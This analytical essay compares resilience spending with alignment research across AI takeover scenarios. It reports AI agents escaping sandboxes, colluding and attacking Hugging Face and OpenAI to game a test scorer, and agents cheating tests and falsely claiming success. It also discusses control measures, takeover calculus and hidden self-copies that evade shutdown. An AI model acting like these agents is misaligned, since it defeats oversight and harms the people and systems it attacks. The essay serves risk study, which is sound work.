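No AI, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or mathematics. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Geist and Moon, looks for such fundamental limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) try to turn them into defences. They borrow the method of security engineers, who combine facts an attacker cannot change into rules for a system, adjust the rules until real people can follow them, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

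In one illustration, Alice and Bob want to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message that they use only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely. Even a perfect codebreaker cannot work out which one was sent, so AIvan has to get at the key or the people who hold it.

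Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that attempts to persuade people may fail or expose the attacker, and that a system can require several people to agree. If an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each official and needs all five to consent, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Requiring more people to consent therefore lowers the AI's chance of success, unlike adding routes, which raises it. As with the ten routes, this calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. If a single false story would convince either all five officials or none, the AI's chance of success goes back up to 50%.

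The two researchers offer all this as a hypothesis. They aim to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, so that human defenders have time to react. They do not promise that these measures would make anyone invulnerable.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sympathetic to RAND's approach but doubts that it would work as described. It notes that several of the proposed safeguards have already failed against humans. The Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, infected equipment that its owners had kept off the internet. The approach also requires people to re-evaluate their security repeatedly and thoroughly, which may take years and so seems to depend on a slow takeoff. An AI might also use new science to develop a weapon, as physicists did with the atomic bomb, and cryptography would not protect against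 it.

The limits are real, but each one protects something specific. Alice and Bob could keep every message secret and still lose control of the world. To change the conclusion in the top row of the table, defenders would need to put a comparably firm obstacle on every route to decisive advantage before takeoff, including routes nobody has imagined.

### Keeping the advantage from arising

Gruetzemacher uses the same research to explain how preparation could keep an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He proposes that defenders start with the easiest weaknesses and work upwards, closing off the attacks that are certain to succeed so that an AI has to rely on ones that may fail. For example, robot hardware could be built to stop working unless people renew a cryptographic permission, with no way for software to override this. In the ten-routes example, the equivalent is lowering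 each route's chance of success from 90% to 10%, which reduces the chance of takeover from near certainty to 65%.

Gruetzemacher adds that uncertainty could deter an AI from trying. If a failed attempt would lead people to destroy it, an AI with a 65% chance of success might prefer to wait. But he notes that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose and may take the gamble. Deterrence helps even less if the AI expects to be much stronger in a month, because it loses nothing by waiting and people gain only that month.

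This is the best argument for resilience against a very capable AI, but its conditions are hard to meet. Gruetzemacher says that experts would have to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep an AI stoppable, and that many measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. His examples also assume that systems secure today would hold against a superintelligence, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater put forward only as a hypothesis. If the programme succeeded, some futures would move out of this scenario band, which would change the scenario weights. A small addition to an unfinished programme would move very few of them, because the attacker can use any gap that remains.

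### A second AI among the defenders

The argument so far assumes that the AI has no equal. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, challenges this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its catastrophic ending, the leading AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030. Buterin objects that this AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

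Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notification of infection by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 people, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. He thinks a high chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not expect a clean victory for humanity.

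These defences would save large numbers of people only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
- The leading AI cannot break into every country's or city's defences at once.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way. He is more hopeful than most about the other two. If everyone has excellent tools for finding software flaws, developers can fix the flaws before release. An AI loyal to its user can also help that person recognize manipulation by a somewhat stronger AI.

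Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about Buterin's earlier proposal to speed up defensive technology, arguing that some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Buterin's eighteenfold reduction also deals with only one kind of threat. He himself accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, which is what usually happens in a fast takeoff to decisive advantage. His case for spreading AI capability widely is therefore a case for making that scenario less likely, and it offers much less to people already in it.

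A strong second AI is also a danger itself. *Option control*, an essay on preventing takeover by limiting what an AI can do, examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. But a group of such agents strong enough to restrain one member is also strong enough to take over if its members cooperate. Even without cooperation, people could lose control if each agent independently stopped obeying. The second AI is a reliable defence only if people can trust it, and alignment research is trying to make that trust possible.

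### Extinction, disempowerment and refuges

Some sceptics doubt that an AI could kill everyone. The world's eight billion people are spread across every continent, many of them far from cities, and an attack that killed 99% of them would leave 80 million survivors. According to the Forum commentary on hardening, RAND researchers were previously unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction.

Their doubt matters to a funder who cares only about extinction, but permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe too. The commentary sketches an AI that kills 1% of the population and frightens the rest into submission. An AI that already ran the economy and the armed forces might not need to kill anyone. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors would not stop either AI. MIRI expects extinction even from an AI that doesn't see people as a threat, because rapid industrial expansion could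 make the planet uninhabitable within months.

Refuges are isolated, well-supplied shelters where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. This is a story, not evidence, but it illustrates the main weakness of refuges. An AI in lasting control can keep searching for decades, while the people inside must stay hidden and supplied the whole time. If the AI doesn't look for them, they survive on a planet it controls and cannot rebuild a civilisation without its permission.

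A refuge would therefore prevent an existential catastrophe only if the AI's control later collapsed, perhaps because its machines broke down and it could not repair them. If we generously assume that a refuge survives the takeover in 30% of cases and that control collapses in 1% of those, the refuge averts catastrophe in 0.3% of cases. Even these cases fit the scenario only loosely, because it assumes that the AI's control lasts. Refuges are better suited to disasters that end, such as a natural pandemic or the years of cold after a huge volcanic eruption, because the people inside can eventually come out.

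## What resilience can do in a slow takeoff or against a limited rogue AI

Preparations are worth much more against an AI that defenders could defeat. A limited rogue AI might be able to break into thousands of computers but still need somewhere to run, money to pay for it and people to do its physical work. If defenders take away any of these, the AI has to find a replacement, and defenders may detect it during the search. In a slow takeoff, people could face systems like this for years before an overwhelming one appears.

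A rogue AI might also stay limited for longer than one would expect given its intelligence. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a system that decides not to build a stronger successor, because it would first have to solve the alignment problem to be sure the successor shared its goals. Instead, it escapes and tries to survive at roughly its current ability. People might then face an opponent they could beat for some time, unless another developer builds a stronger AI.

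### Deny, delay, absorb, recover

Defenders can start by denying the attacker something it needs. If every company that makes DNA screens its orders, an AI that has designed a virus must find a careless supplier, disguise the order or obtain a machine that makes DNA. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring the equipment used for bioengineering, which would make such a machine harder to obtain. Each workaround takes time and may involve someone who becomes suspicious. Governments can also track the most advanced AI chips, so that a large AI system has fewer places to run unnoticed.

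Delay helps if defenders use the time. An attack on a divided computer network fails if

*time the attacker needs > time to detect the attack + time to respond.*

Suppose an intruder takes two hours to get through each internal barrier, and staff need five hours to notice it and two more to cut it off. With three barriers, the intruder reaches the control system after six hours, one hour before staff can stop it. Either adding a fourth barrier or noticing the intruder two hours earlier would save the system. If nobody is monitoring the network, more barriers only delay the loss.

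Some damage will get through, and a well-designed system gives up a part to save the rest. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops. Automatic equipment then disconnects some customers before the imbalance between supply and demand can bring down the whole network.

Recovery can fail if hidden copies of the AI survive. In an example from Gruetzemacher, an AI splits a copy of itself across many home devices and adds a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the copy when it finds reports that governments are reconnecting their networks. The copy can then learn from the first attempt. He recommends restarting computers in a restricted diagnostic mode until investigators are sure the machines are clean. Replacing the network and computing equipment would be safest, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was enormous.

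He would also judge a recovery by the choices it leaves open. A country that restored its electricity by giving one company permanent control of all computing would have lost some of its ability to change course later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several of these defences faced a real attack by AI systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. Agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, got out of their isolated virtual computers and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

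METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to monitoring software that uses AI to separate real warnings from the daily noise. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, and the agents lost access on 13 July. But it is unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the intrusion, because many of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central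 coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why those runs ended.

When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

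OpenAI's response shows the danger of lifting containment too early. Heavy agent activity crashed the shared software store on 4 July. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. After 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests.

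OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates, in hindsight, that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Since then, OpenAI has told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the inequality above, this rule shortens the response time without adding any barriers.

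The attack is weak evidence about stronger systems. These agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI could end their runs. They were also disruptive enough to crash a service they depended on. In the cases METR saw, agents that considered tampering with records of their actions aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An AI seeking lasting control would have good reason to avoid detection and obtain its own computers first. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

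In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That would fit Carlsmith's expectation that more capable systems will be caught less often. The defences worked, but late, and the agents were hardly trying to avoid human attention.

### Making a shutdown survivable

OpenAI could stop its agents by ending a test, but if an AI has spread through cloud servers and company networks, people may have to switch off systems they depend on. Gruetzemacher sorts such responses into three classes. The mildest affects at most a single data centre. The next restricts networks, cloud regions or robots. The most drastic shuts down power and production over wide areas, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

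In his scheme, leaders should use a more drastic class only when the AI threatens to do more damage than the response would. Preparations that reduce the harm of a shutdown, which he calls resilience to containment measures, therefore make it reasonable to act sooner. Leaders have reason to order a shutdown if

*chance of takeover × harm of takeover × chance that the shutdown works > harm of the shutdown.*

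Suppose a takeover would kill all eight billion people, and a shutdown would prevent it half the time but kill 400 million. Leaders should order the shutdown once they think a takeover is more than 10% likely. If food and water plans cut the deaths from a shutdown to 40 million, the threshold falls to 1%. Evidence against an AI usually builds up over time, so leaders with the lower threshold would act earlier, when the AI may have fewer copies and less equipment.

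The lower threshold also means more false alarms. Leaders who act at 1% will usually be wrong, and in this example each mistake still kills 40 million people. Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification before anyone uses the most drastic class of measures, which conflicts with the aim of quicker decisions. His argument is more convincing for the middle class of measures. Good preparation might reduce the harm from a week without the internet enough for leaders to risk a false alarm, but it is hard to imagine it doing the same for a continent-wide blackout.

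Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already worked on it. Modern farming needs electricity for pumps and fertiliser plants, diesel for tractors and computer networks to direct deliveries, so a long shutdown could empty the shops while crops were still in the fields. He cites Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) on feeding people after a global catastrophe, and Jehn and colleagues (2025), who modelled how shocks such as a worldwide loss of infrastructure to cyberattacks would affect the food supply. Plans can include stored grain, hand tools and rationed fuel for the farms that feed the most people, and published models estimate how much spending on such plans would improve safety.

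According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on this research. He also names medicine supplies, backup power and, in cold countries, natural gas in winter as priorities. Governments may have secret plans, but he doubts that they would be adequate in a nationwide crisis.

Without such preparation, leaders would have to choose among crude tools. Vermeer examined three that the United States might use alone and at short notice. The most extreme is exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection.

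The explosions might damage power lines more than the AI's computers. An AI with shielded robots or good backups could then be left better off than the people who attacked it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet by disrupting its address system, changing the routes that data takes or physically disconnecting equipment. Even a partial shutdown could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. The third is to release another AI. A "hunter/killer" program would seek out and delete the rogue, while "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power it needs. Either could escape control. Gruetzemacher thinks such programs would be more useful for removing an AI that people had already contained, because the programs wouldn't immediately cut off its power or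 connections.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to particular data centres. These are the measures most likely to work against a limited rogue AI, and his pessimism about the global tools strengthens the case for preparing them. Leaders can also rehearse the decision to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise costs very little compared with a national food reserve, and it can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to disconnect a network.

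### Whether a credible shutdown deters

Gruetzemacher argues that food reserves and backup power also strengthen deterrence. If a shutdown would starve the population, an AI might reasonably bet that no leader would order it. These preparations make the threat of a shutdown believable, so the AI has to allow for it when it plans.

Resilience can deter an AI that has something to lose. Suppose an AI values lasting control at 100, continued operation under human supervision at 20, and its own destruction at 0. If a failed attempt to take control leads to its destruction, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If a credible threat of shutdown lowers that chance from 30% to 15%, the AI does better to remain under supervision. But if its developer was about to replace it, continued operation might be worth only 2, and an attempt with a 15% chance of success would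 still be worthwhile.

Deterrence also requires the AI to take the threat of punishment into account. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that they were going beyond their task. Even so, METR found that among 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The attack shows that an AI agent can recognise a limit and cross it anyway, though it did not test deterrence, because nobody had threatened to punish the agents.

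A more strategic AI might respond to the threat by disabling the switch first, or by persuading people that it was too dangerous to keep. Deterrence also doesn't help if people lose control by accident, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, because no AI is then planning an attack. A survivable shutdown is worth funding mainly because it might stop an AI. Any deterrent effect is too uncertain to count for much in a budget.

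### Why close contests matter most

Whether resilience prevents an existential catastrophe depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. A simple model makes this precise. Let *d* be the defenders' strength minus the attacker's, and let survival mean that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. If the chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve, then

*chance of survival = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ),*

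where *e* is about 2.718. Chess ratings use the same kind of curve to turn the difference between two players into an expected score. The slope of the curve, which is the rate at which extra defence improves the chance of survival, equals the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of catastrophe.

| Defenders' lead (*d*) | Chance of survival | Rate of gain per unit of defence |
|---|---|---|
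| −5 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

When defenders and the attacker are evenly matched, one more unit of defence raises the chance of survival from 50% to 73%. When defenders are five units behind, the same unit raises it from 0.7% to 1.8%, because the attacker still wins nearly every time. When they are five units ahead, it adds less than half a percentage point, because there is little risk left to remove. Percentage-point gains are the right measure when a funder has to average over several possible futures.

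Defenders who start far behind get increasing returns at first, much as they did when blocking the attacker's ten routes. Five units of defence would take them from −5 to parity and add 49 percentage points, but the first unit would add only one point. A small grant can therefore look useless in this position even if a very large programme would be worthwhile.

Nobody has measured these strengths, and the true curve could have another shape. If luck mattered more, so that each unit of strength counted for half as much, the rate would be 0.125 at parity and about 0.035 at five units behind. Parity would then be less than four times as valuable as a position five units behind, compared with almost forty times in the table. The peak would still be at parity, but its height relative to other positions depends on an assumption that nobody can yet check.

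A funder who doesn't know the size of the lead can average the rates across the possible leads. If leads of −5, 0 and 5 are equally likely, the average rate is about 0.09, and almost all of it comes from the case where the lead is 0 and the contest is even.

Under the model, defending against a limited rogue AI also isn't always worthwhile for a funder concerned with existential risk. Governments can, by definition, defeat a limited rogue AI, and many such AIs would be so weak that humanity would survive without new spending. In those cases, resilience could save a great many lives but would hardly change the chance of an existential catastrophe. It matters far more when people could win but might wait too long, or might cause their own collapse by shutting down the power without a plan for food.

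### The case for resilience in a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff the two sides' strengths change from year to year. If the attacker improves faster than the defenders, their lead shrinks, and

*time bought = defence added ÷ rate at which the lead shrinks.*

Suppose defenders are three units ahead and lose a fifth of a unit each year. They reach parity after fifteen years, and one extra unit of defence delays parity by five years. If they lost one unit a week, the same extra unit would delay parity by only a week. The same physical hardening work therefore gains defenders much more time in a slow takeoff.

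Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, considers how to use that time in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*. The catastrophes are domination and chaos. She discusses the dangers of a rogue AI and of runaway competition, and looks for a path on which coalitions of people and AI systems can still cooperate. She covers topics including secure code, better oversight of AI, and AI tools that help rivals bargain.

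Secure code shows how AI progress could favour the defence. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every input. Writing such proofs by hand takes too long for most software, but AI could write both the program and the proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so engineers wouldn't need to trust the AI. This partly answers the worry that a misaligned AI might sabotage the defenders' tools.

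But a proof covers only what is in the specification. Even if engineers prove that a water company's software never lets the pressure exceed a set limit, an attacker could still persuade an employee to raise the limit.

AI-supported bargaining addresses competition rather than attack. Two governments might both prefer to move more slowly but fail to agree on how to check on each other, and AI tools could help them find terms in time. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that hardening would also protect against people who use an obedient AI to seize power. Ammann's programme needs years in which AI is useful but not yet overwhelming, so it suits a slow takeoff.

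### Surviving the takeoff and losing later

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that advanced AI is fairly kind, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, and that strong defences catch dangerous AIs as they emerge. Even under these optimistic assumptions, it concludes that most biological humans will probably die, or gradually die out, within 10 to 80 years unless people solve the deeper problems of alignment early on.

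Its reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds are easy to copy and change, and eventually at least one line of them will try to acquire resources as fast as it can. If that line started with 1% of all resources and its holdings grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%, it would hold half of all resources after about a century. If AI societies changed a hundred times faster than human ones, that would take about a year. Once the solar system had no unclaimed resources left, a protected Earth would be a valuable resource held by much weaker owners.

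The most direct reply is that advanced AI systems could foresee this and agree to prevent it. The essay accepts that this would work, but only if the systems that still care about people agree while they are strong enough to enforce the agreement. A commenter who favours muddling through argues instead that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for all the consequences of industry, and that trying to control a future nobody can yet see might make things worse. The commenter does not claim that muddling through is likely to end well.

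Both the essay and the replies are speculative, and the essay's author admits considerable uncertainty. If the essay is right, the value of resilience in a slow takeoff depends entirely on how people use the extra time it provides. Ten years of good defences could give researchers time to solve alignment. If they don't solve it, the defences will only have delayed an existential catastrophe.

Humanity could also lose control without an attack, as in the slow capture that Gruetzemacher describes. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. For instance, a ministry might let AI draft its budgets and later set its priorities, and after ten years employ nobody who could do either. Defences such as secure software and spare electrical transformers would not prevent this.

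Hardening can make the problem worse. Giving a data centre its own generators and strong protection against sabotage helps it withstand attacks by a rogue AI, but also makes it harder for people to switch off. If a power grid runs reliably under AI control, its owners have little reason to keep paying engineers who can run it by hand.

One reply is that resilience includes being able to do without AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect growing reliance on AI in power, transport and communications to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the trend with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want safeguards now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. For example, a water company could keep manual valves and run the system by hand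 for one weekend a year.

The preparations that make an emergency shutdown survivable also help here. A country that can feed itself for a month without its networks can risk switching off AI systems it no longer trusts, even if none of them has attacked anyone. Resilience can keep this option available for longer, but institutions must also be willing to use it. Officials may rely on the same systems for advice about whether to switch them off, and a country that shuts its systems down alone may fall behind its rivals.

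## How the value of alignment research changes across the same scenarios

Resilience could be nearly worthless in a fast takeoff and still be the better purchase there, if alignment research is worth even less. Suppose that a misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe 99% of the time. A grant for resilience lowers this to 98.9%, while the same grant for alignment research would prevent one misaligned AI in 2,000. The first grant removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and the second only about 0.05. A funder therefore needs both values in every band. For alignment research,

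*value in a band = share of misaligned AIs that the extra research prevents × chance that such an AI would have caused an existential catastrophe.*

The second factor is close to 100% in a fast takeoff to decisive advantage. It is lower in a slow takeoff, because people may still change course, and lower still for most limited rogue AIs. If the first factor were the same everywhere, alignment research would be worth most in the scenarios where resilience is worth least. But the first factor also varies, partly for reasons that have the opposite effect.

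### One attempt in a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, the first system that could take control must already have acceptable goals, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. Almost all the useful alignment research would therefore have to be done early enough for the developer to use the methods in training. There would also be little of this research, since the danger may never look much more obvious than it does today. People who already worry about the danger would do most of the research, so an early grant would pay for a larger share of the total than in a slower takeoff.

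The main objection is that early alignment methods may be the wrong ones. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky compares them to the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function that most neural networks once used. Researchers took decades to find that a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero, works far better. Yudkowsky expects the people who build the first dangerous system to have only fragile early methods like the sigmoid.

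A method that works on today's systems may also fail on much more capable ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch because they write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive, but a superhuman system might do neither. MIRI likens such tests to watching a candidate play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power. A candidate who knows about the test can behave well until it is over.

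A method may still work when the real situation differs from the test. Engineers can learn from testing small models of bridges in wind tunnels because they know how to allow for the difference in size. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Test results are least likely to carry over if a system behaves well *because* it cannot yet win, since its behaviour then depends on its capability, which will change. If the system is not deceiving anyone, researchers can learn much more from tests on its weaker predecessors.

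Experiments on existing models give mixed evidence about transfer. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes giving nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising superhuman AI. A weak model had to train a stronger one, and the training was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The AI agents closed 97% after five more days. Their best method then closed 94% on mathematics tasks and 47% on programming tasks, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale and thinks the crude scoring may be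 partly to blame.

Transfer can also fail when the model stays the same but people use it differently. Another study from Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A developer who tests one agent and then deploys a thousand is relying on a result from a different situation.

### AI labour in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives researchers more than one attempt at alignment. They can see how one generation of AI fails, change the training and check whether the next generation still has the fault. They can also use each generation to help with alignment research. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe, measure the danger and restrain development when necessary.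 Carlsmith argues that the second loop must either outpace the first or hold it back. If AI speeds up capability research while alignment research still depends on human labour, he expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be easy or people greatly slow development.

The best time for this work is what he calls the sweet spot, when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the defences in place. As a rough guide,

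*time for AI-assisted research = width of the sweet spot ÷ speed of AI progress.*

If AI would take two years to pass through the sweet spot at the old pace, researchers would have one year if it improved twice as fast, and one month if it improved 24 times as fast. A fast takeoff might also supply much more AI labour per month, but extra labour does not shorten every experiment. In one month, an agent could run about 1,400 half-hour experiments one after another, but only ten that take three days each.

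Better defences widen the sweet spot, because an AI must then be more capable before it can take over. In the example, widening it by half would give researchers six more months in the slower case and two more weeks in the faster one. Resilience spending can therefore raise the value of alignment research, especially in a slow takeoff. AI labour also helps with both kinds of work. Carlsmith's examples include AI systems that secure software, watch for rogue AI activity and develop countermeasures to biological weapons, so cheap AI labour does not automatically favour alignment research over resilience.

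Carlsmith is unsure that people will get to use the sweet spot. AI systems capable enough to help with safety research might already be able to take over. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or power-seeking systems might sabotage safety research while doing other work well. He also worries that AI systems could become good at improving AI before they become good at alignment research, that there might be too little time left, or that companies might put too few resources into safety.

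Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no AI sabotages anything. Under the plan, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe to deploy. If ten such judgements each have an independent 95% chance of being right, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are right. The judgements are also hard to make, because many questions in alignment research have no clear test of a correct answer, such as how far results from a weak model apply to a strong one.

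Combining the evidence is another of these difficult tasks. Suppose researchers run ten tests, each of which would miss a deceptive AI half the time. If the tests fail independently, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If they all rest on the same assumption, they could all miss it half the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to spot in AI-written research. The agents share training data and methods, and training them to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers overlook. Some current errors are obvious. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

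### The August 2026 experiment

The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which in this study meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

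Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. Each score measured how much the training had closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores so that a method got no credit unless it improved every test. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also did not let agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

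Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better on almost every fault. The variety of tests mattered, because agents that tried to improve results on only one test did not find methods that worked more generally.

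Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably owed something to luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. According to Anthropic, however, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the *best* human proposal.

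In these tests a strong AI corrected much weaker ones, which is the opposite of what people would need to align a superhuman system. A further test came closer to that need by having Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve this same kind of audit score, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also only two points apart on the general index of ability that the researchers used.

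The study is good evidence that AI can cheaply correct faults that people already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence that AI can correct faults that nobody has thought to test for, or that appear only during days of independent work. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a lucky score. They note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that did try hard could make flawed research look sound.

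The results suggest that AI labour makes alignment research more productive in a slow takeoff, at least for familiar faults. They also give a reason to fund human research early, because the agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known technique, and removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, though in a single trial. If future agents also build on earlier research, a paper written before takeoff could make thousands of later experiments more useful.

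### When many others will pay later

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer early work and work on risks that might arrive early, because extra work is likely to bring diminishing returns and more people are likely to join later. In a slow takeoff, companies and governments would spend years seeing AI systems fail and would pay for much of the research themselves. If every doubling of total spending brings the same amount of progress, a dollar added to an eventual total of $100 billion is worth a hundredth as much as one added to a total of $1 billion.

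Early money keeps more of its value if it pays for something that later money cannot replace, such as training researchers or starting slow lines of work. Companies also have commercial reasons to correct some faults but not others. A developer will probably fix a model that gives in to every mistaken customer, because it is a bad product. Customers may never notice that a model would behave differently if it could escape control, so early money spent on that problem is less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

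Forethought estimates that money and work aimed at preventing an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. Direct research is most valuable towards the short end of that range, and funding towards the long end. The estimate is about when AI arrives, so it applies to takeoff speed only to the extent that the two are correlated.

Later spending would also reduce the value of an early resilience grant, because banks and power companies would pay to harden their own systems after a few serious attacks. This favours resilience over alignment research only if alignment research would attract more of the later money, relative to what each field can use.

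### Developers who skip the methods

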